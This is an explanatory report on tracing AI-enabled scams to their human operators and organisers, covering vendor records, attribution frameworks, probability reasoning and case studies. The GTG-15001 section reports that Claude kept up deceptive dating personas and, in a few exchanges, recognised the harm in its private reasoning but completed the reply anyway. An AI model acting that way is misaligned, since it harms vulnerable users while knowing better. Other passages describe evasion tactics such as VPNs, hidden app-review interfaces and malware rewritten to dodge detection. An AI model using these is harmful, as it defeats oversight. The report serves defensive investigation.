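# Who can attribute AI-enabled fraud to its human operators, and how

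## What does it mean to trace a fraud to the person behind it?

In AI-enabled fraud, the people running the scheme use artificial intelligence for some part of the work. They might use a chatbot to write or translate messages, generate a photograph for a dating profile, or copy the voice of a victim's relative for a phone call. Most of these types of fraud, such as romance scams, fake investments and bogus jobs, predate the technology. The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 was its first to count AI-related complaints. It listed 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The true number is probably higher, since many victims never complain and many cannot tell that AI was used.

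Attribution means linking an activity to the account, group or person responsible for it, with a stated degree of confidence. This is hard in fraud cases because the evidence is split among different companies and the victim. The model vendor (a company that runs an AI model and sells access to it) has the text that scammers typed in, the bank has the payment records, and the victim has weeks of conversation with an invented person.

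Operators also need to be distinguished from organisers. An operator runs the fraud day to day, for instance by writing prompts or talking to victims. An organiser directs the fraud or takes its profits, and may never use the AI account.

### One scam, from the first advertisement to the last payment

OpenAI, the vendor of ChatGPT, splits scams into a "ping" (cold contact), a "zing" (stirring up emotion) and a "sting" (extracting money). It introduced this breakdown in *Operation "Wrong Number"* (2025), about a fake-job scam aimed at people in Britain. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fuller case, "Date Bait", a fake dating agency for young men in Indonesia.

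The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for "Klub Romantis", a supposed high-end escort service, and paid to show them on social media to men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads linked to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. It offered a menu of women and relationships, then sent the target to the messaging app Telegram through a tracking link and a promo code. By this point, several companies have records that could help identify the scammers. The advertising platform has the advertiser's account, payment details and choice of keywords. OpenAI has the prompts that produced the ads. The hosting provider, which rents out servers and web space, has a customer file for whoever put the chatbot online. The tracking link, which the scammers presumably added to measure their sales, connects an advertisement to a particular chat.

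The zing began on Telegram, where human operators used ChatGPT and other replies were automated through an API, which lets a program send requests to a model. These messages steered targets to dating sites named "LoveCode" and "SexAction", where AI-generated announcements congratulated imaginary clients on their prizes. A "mentor" then took over and used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing the target to complete paid "missions".

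Other scams add voices and faces at this stage. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) lists cloned voices of relatives supposedly in a crisis and live video calls with supposed executives or police. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, the guarded sites from which crime groups run online fraud. They found that brief video calls, in which a scammer uses a swapped face to "verify" the invented person, had become routine.

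The messaging platform has the scammers' accounts and their contact lists. The AI vendor may have both sides of a conversation, because an operator who needs translation pastes in the victim's message as well as the reply. If the fraud runs through a phone app, the app store has the developer's account.

In the sting that followed, each mission cost more than the last, and targets paid by bank transfer or digital wallet for things like a "VIP card" or a hotel deposit. The scammers called the final and largest demand the "kill" and presented it as a settlement or a verification deposit. Once they thought they had got as much as they could from a victim, they blocked him on Telegram and marked the case closed.

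The payment processor that moves the money has the recipient's account details. But the account holder may be a money mule, someone who receives stolen money and passes it on. Some scams use cryptocurrency instead. In the Wrong Number case, a "mentor" told one recruit to buy £20 worth and transfer it to an unnamed merchant. The purchase and transfer leave a wallet address and, if the recruit bought through an exchange, the exchange's record of the purchase.

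Of all these parties, the victim often sees the widest range of evidence, though in little depth. The FBI asks people who report a scam for the phone numbers, email addresses, bank accounts and cryptocurrency addresses they dealt with, and how the contact began. Scammers sometimes add to this evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network whose scammers made victims send screenshots of their transfers.

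OpenAI's account of Date Bait relies mainly on what the scammers typed into its products. Those inputs suggested that they were targeting hundreds of people at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure. A vendor also may not see every message. In the Wrong Number case, the routine opening messages on WhatsApp and Telegram did not appear to come from OpenAI's models.

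### What AI hides and what it records

Foreign fraudsters used to give themselves away by bad grammar or an odd accent. The FBI warns that generative tools correct "human errors that might otherwise serve as warning signs". Investigators lose clues too, because the same errors could point to a writer's first language or suggest that one person wrote two messages.

All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to polish drafts, generate replies from pasted chat histories, and write to victims with native-level fluency in languages from Arabic to Italian. The researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so the interviews don't measure how common the practice is across the industry, but they make it hard to believe that it is rare.

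Scammers also try to hide their use of AI. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes operations, probably Cambodian, that told the model to remove em-dashes from its output because readers had begun to treat them as a sign of AI writing.

The same page describes a case in which OpenAI could see the clue but the target could not. A target who joined a certain WhatsApp investment group would find about half a dozen people chatting about trades, one of them an "expert" and the rest investors of varying confidence. The target saw no trace of Chinese, but the scammers had translated the whole conversation in a single request to OpenAI that contained the Chinese original.

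Scam businesses also leave office records with the AI vendor. The Date Bait workers had ChatGPT produce daily reports that listed each victim, the staff assigned and the estimated "kill" value. They also used it to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to track departments such as "Lead Generation" and "Reception Team". A few users identified themselves as scam workers in Cambodia, including one who gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. A centre in Myanmar used the model to assign desks and dormitory places and to manage its accounts. Twenty years ago, most of this would have stayed in a notebook or on an office computer. A paid API account also creates a bill linked to some means of payment.

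How far the new records make up for the lost clues depends on where the model runs. The victim receives polished text either way, but a vendor has a record only if the scammers used its service. An open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run privately, leaves no such record. Even when a vendor has a record, the account may not identify the scammers. Of the 34 insiders, 30 told Gressel and colleagues that operators had instructions to reach ChatGPT through a VPN, a service that hides the user's network address. Insiders also described strict orders to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. Scam managers seem to worry more about the Chinese government reading their prompts than about an American company doing so.

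### The ladder from activity to organiser

Herbert Lin, in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016), separates three answers to the question of who is responsible for an attack on a computer: the machine it came from, the human being who pressed the keys, and the party ultimately responsible. Lin was writing about hacking, but the distinction carries over well. Fraud needs a few more rungs:

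1. An activity cluster is a set of accounts, servers or payments that belong together. Investigators can assemble one without any idea who is behind it, and Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, does so as a matter of method.
2. An account is one customer record at one company, such as a ChatGPT login, an advertiser profile or a bank account.
3. A device or server is the machine from which somebody used the account, or on which the fake website ran.
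4. An alias is a handle or working name that one person uses, ideally in several places.
5. A named operator is a real person whom the evidence puts at the keyboard or on the phone.
6. The organiser is the person who gave the orders or kept the money.

In the Date Bait report, OpenAI reached the second rung, banning a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer. It said only that the activity "very likely" originated in Cambodia. It published no names, although the translated messages clearly showed that there was a layer of supervisors.

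Suppose an investigator has a court order for a platform's records on a dating profile run from one of the compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied. The name on the profile is real but belongs to a stranger, because scammers often set up such profiles with identity documents bought for $70 to $100. The network address belongs to a VPN company. If the company's logs, by unusual luck, lead to one computer in one office, the investigator still can't tell from the computer who typed the messages, because several workers may have shared the persona. Even if a former colleague identifies the worker who typed them, that worker had to hand the victim to a manager before the large sums moved, and may know the manager only by a nickname.

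Anyone who starts from chat logs will mostly find junior operators, many of them coerced, because most of the staff do the early work. In one Myanmar division of about 300 people, Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of the staff made contact with victims and built trust. The other 13% handled the final extraction of money, laundering, technical systems and general management. These figures come from a single division, but insiders across the study described the same handover between the two groups. The roles of operator and organiser can also overlap, since a specialist who talks victims into the last payment is an operator but, by keeping a cut, is also something of an organiser.

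A name found early can also be misleading. A bank can often name the holder of a receiving account within minutes, but that person may be a mule who never spoke to the victim. Lin's analogy is that the owner of a car that killed a pedestrian was not necessarily the driver.

A machine's location or keyboard language narrows the search for the person operating it, and that person's associates narrow the search for whoever is in charge. These are only clues, and identifying either one requires further evidence.

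### How much proof, and for what

Many uses of attribution do not require the highest level of attribution. Lin argues that the confidence an investigator needs depends on the action someone intends to take, and in fraud cases the required confidence varies widely.

| Use | What the evidence must identify | Proof needed |
|---|---|---|
| Banning an account | The account | The company's own judgement that the user broke its rules |
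| Warning other companies | A cluster and its indicators (traces such as domains or wallet addresses that others can search for) | Enough overlap to show that the traces belong together |
| Holding up a payment (UK) | The payment | "Reasonable grounds to suspect" fraud or dishonesty |
| Winning a civil suit | A defendant | Preponderance of the evidence: more likely than not |
| Publishing a name | A person | No single threshold; the publisher's own standards and the law of defamation |
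| Convicting | A person, that person's acts and, for fraud, intent | Beyond reasonable doubt |

The payment rule comes from Britain's Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024, in force since 30 October of that year. Payment firms may hold a suspicious outgoing payment for up to four business days while they investigate, according to guidance from the country's financial regulator, the FCA (*Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments*, 2024). Suspicion is a low bar, but it is appropriate here because the hold ends within days and an innocent customer faces only a delay. Firms also need to act quickly, since a bank that waited for proof of who was behind the receiving account would usually find it empty.

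Bans take even less effort and achieve little. OpenAI reports that large scam centres very often respond by starting again after changing some of their habits. This is one reason companies share indicators with each other.

Publication is unlike the other cases in the table. A journalist or amateur investigator can name someone to millions of people without a judge or regulator first checking the evidence, and a later correction will not reach everyone who saw the name. A mistake is closer in harm to a wrongful charge than to a wrongful ban, but how well the evidence is checked beforehand depends on the publisher.

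A vendor can ban an account without identifying the person behind it, but a criminal prosecution has to prove who that person was. Chat logs may prove that an account was used to draft the messages that cost a victim their savings. The prosecution must still show that the defendant was using the account and knew what the messages were for. OpenAI's finding that the Date Bait accounts very likely operated from Cambodia was more than enough for a ban, but a prosecutor could not charge anyone on that basis.

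## How do investigators get from traces to a named person?

Most published attribution methods come from specialists in hacking, especially hacking by governments. Fraud investigators can borrow much from these methods, including ways to organise evidence and express uncertainty. But an analyst of state espionage may only need to name a military unit, while a fraud prosecutor needs a person to charge.

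### Frameworks from the study of hacking

*The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) breaks hostile activity down into events in which an adversary uses a capability (a tool or technique) over some infrastructure (such as servers, domains or email accounts) against a victim. These four features form the corners of a diamond. An analyst who knows one feature uses it to look for the others, which is called pivoting.

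If a victim reports the address of a fake investment site, an analyst can search for other sites with the same registration details, then for people who lost money on those sites, and then for the scripts the scammers used on them. A blank corner of the diamond model shows where to look next. Caltagirone and colleagues expected the adversary corner to be blank in most cases, at least at first.

"The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis" separates the adversary operator, who carries out the intrusion, from the adversary customer, who benefits from it. This is close to the difference between a fraud's operator and its organiser. The paper also notes that the machine a victim sees as the attacker often belongs to an intermediary, who may know nothing about the attack. A money mule's bank account has a similar role in a scam.

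Analysts attach a separate confidence value to every feature, but Caltagirone and colleagues deliberately left the scale undefined. Their model helps analysts organise evidence and find gaps, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough to name someone.

Lin describes a scenario in which the machine, the person at the keyboard and the party ultimately responsible are in different places. George, who is in Greece, takes over a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, aged 84, and uses it to attack a US Defense Department computer. George is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group whose head, Sergey, is a friend of an officer in Russia's security service.

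Investigators can identify Karen by finding which internet provider owns the network address and subpoenaing it for the subscriber's name. This fails if the provider has deleted its logs or puts many customers behind one address. Showing that George was at the Greek keyboard takes other evidence. In the scenario, Chinese hackers have favoured the same malware before, and George asked about the target's security on a private forum eight days before the attack. Lin thinks investigators need either many weak clues pointing to a person or a few strong ones.

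Lin adds that a fingerprint, a photograph or a distinctive typing rhythm can identify someone only if investigators have a record to compare it with. Voice cloning makes identification harder, because the voice on a scam call may match a real person who had no part in the scam.

Lin thinks one could make a plausible case that Greece, China, the crime group or Russia is ultimately responsible for George's attack, and that the choice is partly political. Fraud is simpler in this respect, since a court can ask who gave the orders and who took the money.

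*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty, rather than a problem investigators either solve or fail to solve, with work at three levels. Technical analysts establish how the intruders got in. Operational analysts combine those findings with other information to describe the attack as a whole and profile the attacker. At the strategic level, senior analysts and officials judge who is responsible and why. Certainty tends to fall from the technical level to the strategic level, because questions about software often have definite answers, while questions about motive call for competing hypotheses.

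Rid and Buchanan thought only states had enough sources, such as intercepted calls, to attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty. They aimed to identify an organisation or government, and individuals were useful mainly as links to it. In one of their cases, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike used registration data to connect the handle "cpyy" to a real name, then found an online photo album whose pictures led to a Chinese army building in Shanghai.

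Another example, the online drug market Silk Road, is closer to fraud. Its operator advertised the site under a username he had also used years earlier to ask for technical help, in a post that included an email address with his real name.

None of these sources sets a numerical threshold for naming anyone, but Unit 42 has published some. *From clusters to actors*, a September 2025 conference talk by Wilhoit and Falcone, presented Unit 42's framework as a way to get beyond guesswork and intuition. Under Unit 42's rules, an activity cluster normally needs at least two related events, such as a phishing email to one bank and an infection at another that involve the same malicious file. Analysts must write down why they think the link is more than coincidence.

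Analysts promote a cluster to a "temporary threat group" only when they are confident that a single actor is behind it, normally after watching it for at least six months. The top level, "named threat actor", requires high confidence, strong evidence from several reliable sources, and multiple items of evidence for every corner of the Diamond Model. A review board discusses the findings before each promotion.

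A "named" group here has a code name, whereas a fraud case needs the real names of people. Unit 42 uses code names such as Stately Taurus. Microsoft uses weather terms, such as "Typhoon" for groups from China and "Tempest" for financially motivated groups, and gives new groups a temporary label until it has high confidence about their origin or identity. A fraud gang could reach the top of Unit 42's scale without anyone knowing any member's real name. The six-month wait also suits espionage better than fraud, because a scam centre may change its accounts and domains several times in that period, and the victims' money will be gone.

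### Words and grades for doubt

Attribution reports often use terms like "likely" and "very likely". Intelligence Community Directive 203, the official standard for American intelligence work, defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80%, "very likely" as 80 to 95% and "almost certain" as 95 to 99%. Unit 42 follows the intelligence community's wording. OpenAI wrote that the Date Bait scam "very likely" originated in Cambodia, which on this scale would leave a 5 to 20% chance that it came from somewhere else. Companies may use these terms more loosely, so it helps to check whether a report defines them.

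Confidence describes how good the evidence behind a judgement is, which is different from probability. One can be highly confident that a coin has an even chance of landing heads. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a report on abuse of its Claude models, Anthropic reported high confidence that two clusters of accounts used for a Chinese surveillance operation belonged to the same actor, but only medium confidence that this actor was a contractor with government clients. Linking accounts to each other is often easier than working out who is using them.

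Unit 42 also grades each piece of evidence on the Admiralty System, which uses a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. Unit 42's own monitoring data gets an A by default. But a network address gets a 4, "doubtfully true", because one address can host many unrelated services and its use can change quickly. Analysts can raise that grade if, for example, they find the address in the code of malware that is actively contacting it. An F or a 6 means that the analyst has no basis for a judgement, not that the analyst thinks the source is unreliable or the information false.

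Grading a source separately from its claims is particularly useful in AI-enabled fraud. Suppose a victim honestly describes a video call with a doctor called Daniel. The victim might deserve a B as a source, but the claim that Daniel exists might deserve a 5, "improbable", since scammers now swap faces on such calls. A single grade for the account would understate either the victim's honesty or the chance that Daniel is an invention.

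Grades and numbers can also make a judgement look more exact than it is. Rid and Buchanan warned that even the Diamond Model's mathematical notation may imply too much precision.

### Combining clues: an invented example

In this invented example, a company has 10,000 customers, and investigators know that exactly one of them ran a scam. Before they look at any evidence, the chance that a particular customer, Ana, ran it is 1 in 10,000, or odds of 1 to 9,999.

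Investigators can weigh each clue by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of finding the clue if a suspect, Ana, is the operator, divided by the probability of finding it if she isn't. Suppose the scam account and Ana's own account have the same recovery email, the address used for resetting a password. If Ana is the operator, there is a 50% chance that she carelessly reused her address. If she isn't, there is a 0.1% chance of a match anyway, perhaps because of a shared mailbox. The likelihood ratio is therefore 500.

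Multiplying the starting odds by 500 gives odds of 500 to 9,999, or a chance of about 5%. The chance is low even with such a striking clue because, with a 0.1% chance of an innocent match, about ten of the other 9,999 customers would show the same link.

Ana is also usually online at the hours when the scam account is active. Many innocent customers are online then too, so this clue has a ratio of only 4. The two accounts have used the same network address, a clue with a ratio of 5.

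| Evidence | Combined ratio | Chance that Ana is the operator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.01% |
| Recovery email (500) | 500 | 4.8% |
| Recovery email, working hours (4) | 2,000 | 17% |
| Recovery email, working hours, network address (5) | 10,000 | 50% |
| The same clues, but the address is a reseller's proxy (1.2) | 2,400 | 19% |
| The same clues with the proxy, plus a payout to Ana's bank account (1,000) | 2,400,000 | 99.6% |

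Three clues all seem to point at Ana, but together they raise the chance that she ran the scam only to about even. Investigators then discover that the network address belongs to an account reseller's proxy, which relays requests for many customers. Sharing that address is therefore very weak evidence, and the chance falls to 19%. The decisive evidence is the discovery that money from the scam went to Ana's bank account.

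Multiplying ratios this way is valid only if the clues are independent, meaning that, whether or not Ana is the operator, finding one clue doesn't change the probability of finding the next. Suppose innocent customers match the recovery email mainly because they share an office mailbox. People in one office also tend to keep the same hours and use the same internet connection. Anyone who matches the email will then match the hours and the address, so the hours and address can't distinguish Ana from her colleagues. The combined ratio is still 500, and the chance that Ana is the operator is about 5%, not 50%.

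The same mistake is easy to make with written sources. Two news articles that repeat a name from the same forum post count as one clue. Unit 42 therefore looks for corroboration from independent sources.

The result also depends on the starting odds. If there is only an even chance that the operator is among the 10,000 customers, the probability falls from 50% to 33%. Investigators can seldom measure these figures well in real cases, so the arithmetic is more useful as a check on intuition, especially the intuition that several matching details must add up to proof.

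### Skill and language as clues

Investigators of hacking have long treated skill as a clue. Rid and Buchanan's main example was Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. It used four or five "zero-days", flaws unknown to the software's makers, and this helped narrow the suspects to a few governments.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. One Chinese-speaking espionage group had Claude search network equipment for flaws around the clock, and one of its automated workflows found more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. Two of the group's operators were undergraduates. In another case, a lone French-speaking activist broke into several websites and took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including people's political opinions.

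Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they show what unskilled or lone attackers can do, not how often they do it. These cases don't undermine the reasoning about Stuxnet, because its makers also needed rare centrifuges to test it on, and a language model can't supply those.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) provides broader evidence from 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers gave each account a risk score. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, technical skill correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of the score, and the number of hacking techniques an account used correlated at 0.27 with risk. The median account used AI for 16 techniques, a range that might have suggested a well-resourced group five years earlier. These findings support Anthropic's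 conclusion only indirectly, because the researchers measured how worrying each account's use of AI was rather than who was behind it.

If the conclusion is right, the capability corner of the Diamond Model is now less useful for telling one group from another. Unit 42 treats tools that evolve steadily as a sign of a single actor, and sudden changes as a possible sign of several. But Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking espionage group whose AI agents rewrote its malware whenever a security product detected it. An analyst who saw only the malware could mistake that group for several. Analysts could also mistake unrelated gangs for one group, since gangs that use the same model may produce similar scripts.

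Skill was always a weaker clue in fraud, because few scams need a zero-day. Investigators learned more from language and from the number of victims a gang could handle at once, which roughly indicated the size of its staff. Automated replies have made the number of victims much less informative. They also make working hours harder to interpret, since a program can reply at any time of night. The ratio of 4 in Ana's case would make sense for the hours when a person logs in, but not for those when a bot sends messages.

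Language clues were never hard to fake, as Rid and Buchanan said in 2014. Edwards (2017) made the wider point that people can copy, alter or create digital records and invent identities. Misleading investigators about language used to take a fluent speaker or careful planning, but now it happens as a side effect of ordinary AI translation.

The AI vendor may still see the operator's own language, as in the WhatsApp investment group that OpenAI described. Anthropic saw Claude write messages in Syrian dialect and reports in Chinese for a China-based operation that tried to recruit people in Syria. For an investigator who has only the victim's messages, fluent text now has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because a native speaker and a foreign gang are about equally likely to write it.

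Vendor records can also mislead. Anthropic found that one hacker used stolen API keys, the codes that give a program access to a paid account, to run a campaign for a month. Anyone who followed the billing details would have found the victims of the theft.

### The money trail

Fraud leaves financial records that espionage usually doesn't, because a scammer needs the money to arrive somewhere a person can spend it. A monetary motive is also easier to identify than a political one, as Rid and Buchanan noted.

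Caltagirone and colleagues' Diamond Model treats money mainly as something the attacker spends, for example on domains. A fraud leaves a trail of spending (advertisements, web hosting, AI subscriptions) and also a trail of proceeds. The spending often leads to the people who run the scam day to day, since someone has to set up and pay for the accounts. The proceeds are a better route to the organiser than the chat logs, which lead mostly to junior workers.

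Payments also connect victims who don't know each other. If two people lost money to different fake romantic partners but sent it to the same cryptocurrency wallet, the shared wallet would meet Unit 42's usual minimum for a cluster. Fraud victims often still have the account number they paid, whereas espionage victims may not know they have lost anything.

The identity records behind payments are also unusually strong. Much of the difficulty in tracing hackers arises because the internet carries traffic without checking who sent it. Lin points out that a bank can identify its customers even if the network can't. A suspect who used a VPN for every chat may still have given a bank a passport and a home address.

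That is why the payout in Ana's case had a ratio of 1,000. But the figure depends on Ana having controlled the account. If she had rented it to the gang, or a recruiter had persuaded her to forward payments as part of a supposed job, a payout there would be much less surprising even if she had never written to a victim. With a ratio of 10 instead of 1,000, the chance that she is the operator drops from over 99% to about 71%. To find out which figure is closer, investigators would need to see whether Ana kept the money and spent it or forwarded nearly all of it within the hour.

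## What can the company that runs the AI model see?

A bank may be able to tell whether someone like Ana kept the money from a scam, while a model vendor usually can't. But the vendor may have the scammers' own messages and office records. These help most when the account belongs to the scammers and the vendor has not yet deleted the text, though often one of those conditions isn't met.

### What a vendor records

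OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists the data the company collects from ChatGPT users. Account holders give their name, contact details and date of birth, and paying customers add payment information. OpenAI also collects the IP address, time and device details of each visit, and it has the prompts, uploaded files and the model's replies. Users can let ChatGPT read their phone's address book, which could identify a scammer's associates.

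| Record | What it may show | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Name and contact details | A real person | Users can invent them or use a disposable email address |
| Payment details | A cardholder, or other accounts that use the same card | The card may be stolen or virtual |
| Network address, device and time zone | A rough location, or other accounts on the same machine | VPNs hide the location, and many people can share one proxy |
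| Prompts and files | Language, victims, staff and plans | Scammers may boast, or paste in other people's words |
| The model's replies | Messages that victims may have received | The scammers may have edited them or never sent them |

Unlike a bank, a vendor mostly relies on what the user types into a form, though Anthropic can demand proof of identity from accounts that look suspicious. Any single record may be false, so investigators depend heavily on links between accounts. In one case, Anthropic investigated an account with a randomly generated email address and found that its logins came through the same proxies as an account farm it had already banned. The account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers.

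Content can link accounts too. In February 2026 OpenAI described "False Witness", a scam that offered to help fraud victims recover their losses. The scammers invented at least six law firms and sometimes used the same fake attorney for several of them. In a separate case that did not involve a scam, the users of some accounts drafted emails for a supposed consultancy in Hong Kong. They wrote their prompts in simplified Chinese characters, although people in Hong Kong typically use traditional ones, and they were mostly active during mainland office hours. OpenAI took this as a sign that the operators were in mainland China.

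### How long the records last

OpenAI keeps ChatGPT conversations until the user deletes them, then removes them within 30 days. It may keep data from a banned account for longer. For API requests, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can contain prompts and replies, for up to 30 days by default. It can keep these logs for longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people.

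The more a gang automates its conversations, the sooner the text may disappear. Suppose a gang's chatbot uses the API to write to a victim in March, and nothing in the messages attracts attention. The victim pays in April, realises what happened in May and goes to the police, who send the vendor a court order in June. The vendor still knows who paid for the API account, but it has probably deleted the March messages. If a worker had typed the same messages into ChatGPT and never deleted them, the police could still read them.

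Anthropic keeps a chat longer if its automated systems flag it as a violation. It can then keep the chat for up to two years and the scores those systems gave it for up to seven. Someone investigating in the fourth year could therefore learn that Anthropic's systems had flagged the chat, but could no longer read it.

Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, so the vendor does not store their prompts or the replies. Anthropic makes exceptions to comply with the law or combat misuse, and it always keeps the results of its automated checks. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns of misuse across related requests from these customers. OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of a suspected problem. The customer receives the full alert and chooses whether to share the content.

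This arrangement suits an honest customer that has one dishonest user. But if the customer is part of the fraud, only a suspect can read the evidence. OpenAI can also stop offering a particular customer a model on zero-retention terms, and then read flagged content, if it needs to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It notifies the customer in writing first, so a gang would have time to leave.

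Since June 2026 Anthropic has required that data from its most capable models be kept for 30 days, even for customers with zero-retention contracts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. In August Anthropic moved to soften the rule by letting eligible companies keep the data on their own servers or with certain cloud providers. The rule has had little bearing on fraud so far. The scams Anthropic reported in September 2026 all ran on less capable models, which the rule does not cover.

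### From an automated flag to a human investigator

Vendors use classifiers, programs that score text for signs of a violation, and their employees don't read most conversations. For the models under its 30-day rule, Anthropic lets a small group of approved reviewers open a conversation if, for example, a classifier has flagged it. Each access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

The best-documented example of a flag that led to an investigation comes from biology. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request to help write a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Anthropic's investigators looked further, partly because the work was planned at a military institute. They traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of researchers access to AI models in places where Anthropic does not offer its service. The platform used a zero-retention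 service to hide the researchers' prompts, but its developers did their own work outside that service, through resellers and fake accounts, and described the researchers there as customers. Anthropic seems to have learned about the platform mainly from the developers' own activity. It banned the accounts, but the platform's operator was back within days.

Fraud is harder for classifiers to detect. OpenAI found that most of the scammers it banned in 2025 asked for fairly simple things, such as translation. A request to translate an affectionate message looks the same whether it comes from a scammer or from someone with a partner abroad.

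That may be why leads in fraud cases so often come from outside. WhatsApp supplied the lead on the Poipet network. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) says an independent researcher tipped the company off about a Telegram bot that helped its users run romance scams. The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users and advertised Claude as its "high EQ model". Anthropic also used public reporting to find many accounts belonging to North Koreans who had obtained remote jobs under false identities. One scam network in Cambodia even texted an OpenAI investigator.

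Anthropic's staff also search for suspicious activity themselves. Clio, a tool that analyses conversations automatically while protecting users' privacy, led them to a Russian-speaking malware developer.

Victims also leave evidence with AI vendors. OpenAI said in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, up to three times as often as scammers used it. It also said it had seen ChatGPT help people recognise scams by every operation in its report. If so, OpenAI can sometimes match a message that a target pasted into ChatGPT with the operation that sent it. That could lead investigators from a scammer's account to a witness who knows where the money went, although OpenAI has not described using matches this way.

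Banning accounts quickly can leave a company with less evidence about who runs them. In October 2024 a North Korean hacking group opened four accounts with Anthropic, using network addresses and domains that security researchers had already published. Anthropic's automated systems banned two of the accounts immediately, and the group abandoned the others. None of the four ever submitted a prompt, so the quick response prevented misuse but left Anthropic with no conversations to examine for evidence about the people involved.

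### The Poipet network

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned a network of ChatGPT accounts behind several kinds of scam. Some workers posed as romantic partners or investment experts, and others as police officers collecting fines. They also generated forged passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations. OpenAI did not say what was in the lead it received from WhatsApp, but WhatsApp could have known the phone numbers and contacts of the accounts that sent the messages.

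OpenAI judged that the network "very likely" originated in Cambodia and was "likely" in or around Poipet, a city on the Thai border. It did not define these terms or explain the basis for either judgement. One plausible basis is the advertisements that the network made for "chatter" jobs in Poipet, which promised flights, meals, accommodation and work permits. OpenAI also pointed to public reports of scam compounds in the city. Those reports make Poipet a more likely location for any Cambodian scam, but they don't link this particular network to the city.

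Records about staff may be the most useful for attribution. Users kept lists of workers' debts, salary deductions, disciplinary fines and loan repayments, and they translated discussions about visa overstays and recruitment bonuses. Some conversations referred to apparent detention, escape attempts and whether people forced to work in scams could face prosecution.

Whoever records the fines may take orders directly from the person who sets them and, unlike most of the workers who write to victims, probably knows who works for whom. Investigators with access to the record-keeper's account could look for names, phone numbers or payment details and compare them with the testimony of former workers. That account would be a better place to start than the romantic conversations that harmed victims.

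The same lists could also identify people the network had trafficked. OpenAI said it could not determine any particular worker's circumstances, and it published no names. It shared indicators with other companies and the authorities.

OpenAI could not verify how much harm the network had done. The scammers' conversations suggested that they had dealt with hundreds of targets, and they mentioned individual victims who had lost thousands of dollars. But workers who are in debt to their employer have a reason to exaggerate their results. Payment records could test some of these claims. If a worker uploaded a screenshot of a victim's transfer to ChatGPT, the image might show the receiving account.

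### The dating apps behind GTG-15001

In September 2026, Anthropic described a business it labels GTG-15001 as an app studio based in China. According to Anthropic, the studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps aimed at people in the United States, and then to play the AI personas that made up about three out of four profiles in a user's feed. The apps were advertised as having only human users.

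Users got a limited number of matches and messages and bought more with in-app coins. The studio's instructions told each persona never to reveal that it was automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to move the conversation through a fixed series of stages. When users wanted proof that their matches were real, the studio had gig workers make live video calls and follow them on social media. For each message, the workers tapped one of three replies suggested by another company's model. The software also faked likes and profile visits, and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot.

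Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 personas talking with at least 25,000 people. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 94 per person. These figures are firmer than OpenAI's estimates for Poipet because Anthropic could count the traffic on its own systems instead of relying on what scammers told each other. Anthropic gave no figure for how much the users paid, but the app stores and payment processors would have that information.

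Despite this volume, no single exchange showed the deception. The studio's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, read like that of an ordinary companion or role-play app. Users of such apps normally know that the character is artificial. The conversations did not reveal that these users had been told the personas were real people, or that they were paying to continue. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude identified the harm in its private reasoning, sometimes after a user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, but completed the reply anyway.

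The studio's developer documentation helped Anthropic learn how the apps worked. Anthropic doesn't say how it saw this documentation, but the most likely explanation is the studio's use of Claude to write the apps. The apps contained an interface that appeared only while an app store was reviewing them, and they could hide a browser that sent payments to outside processors. The studio varied the names in its code across versions so that the stores' similarity checks would not connect them. As with the biology platform, Anthropic learned more from the developers' work than from their customers' conversations.

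Anthropic published domain names (including one for the gig workers' web app), a network address, a server on Google Cloud, two app package names and ten of the apps' brand names. It did not publish the studio's name, and it gave the publisher identities from the app stores directly to Apple and Google. Apple or Google could use a package name, which identifies an app in a store, to find the developer's account. An ordinary reader would have to rely on public information about the domains and brand names.

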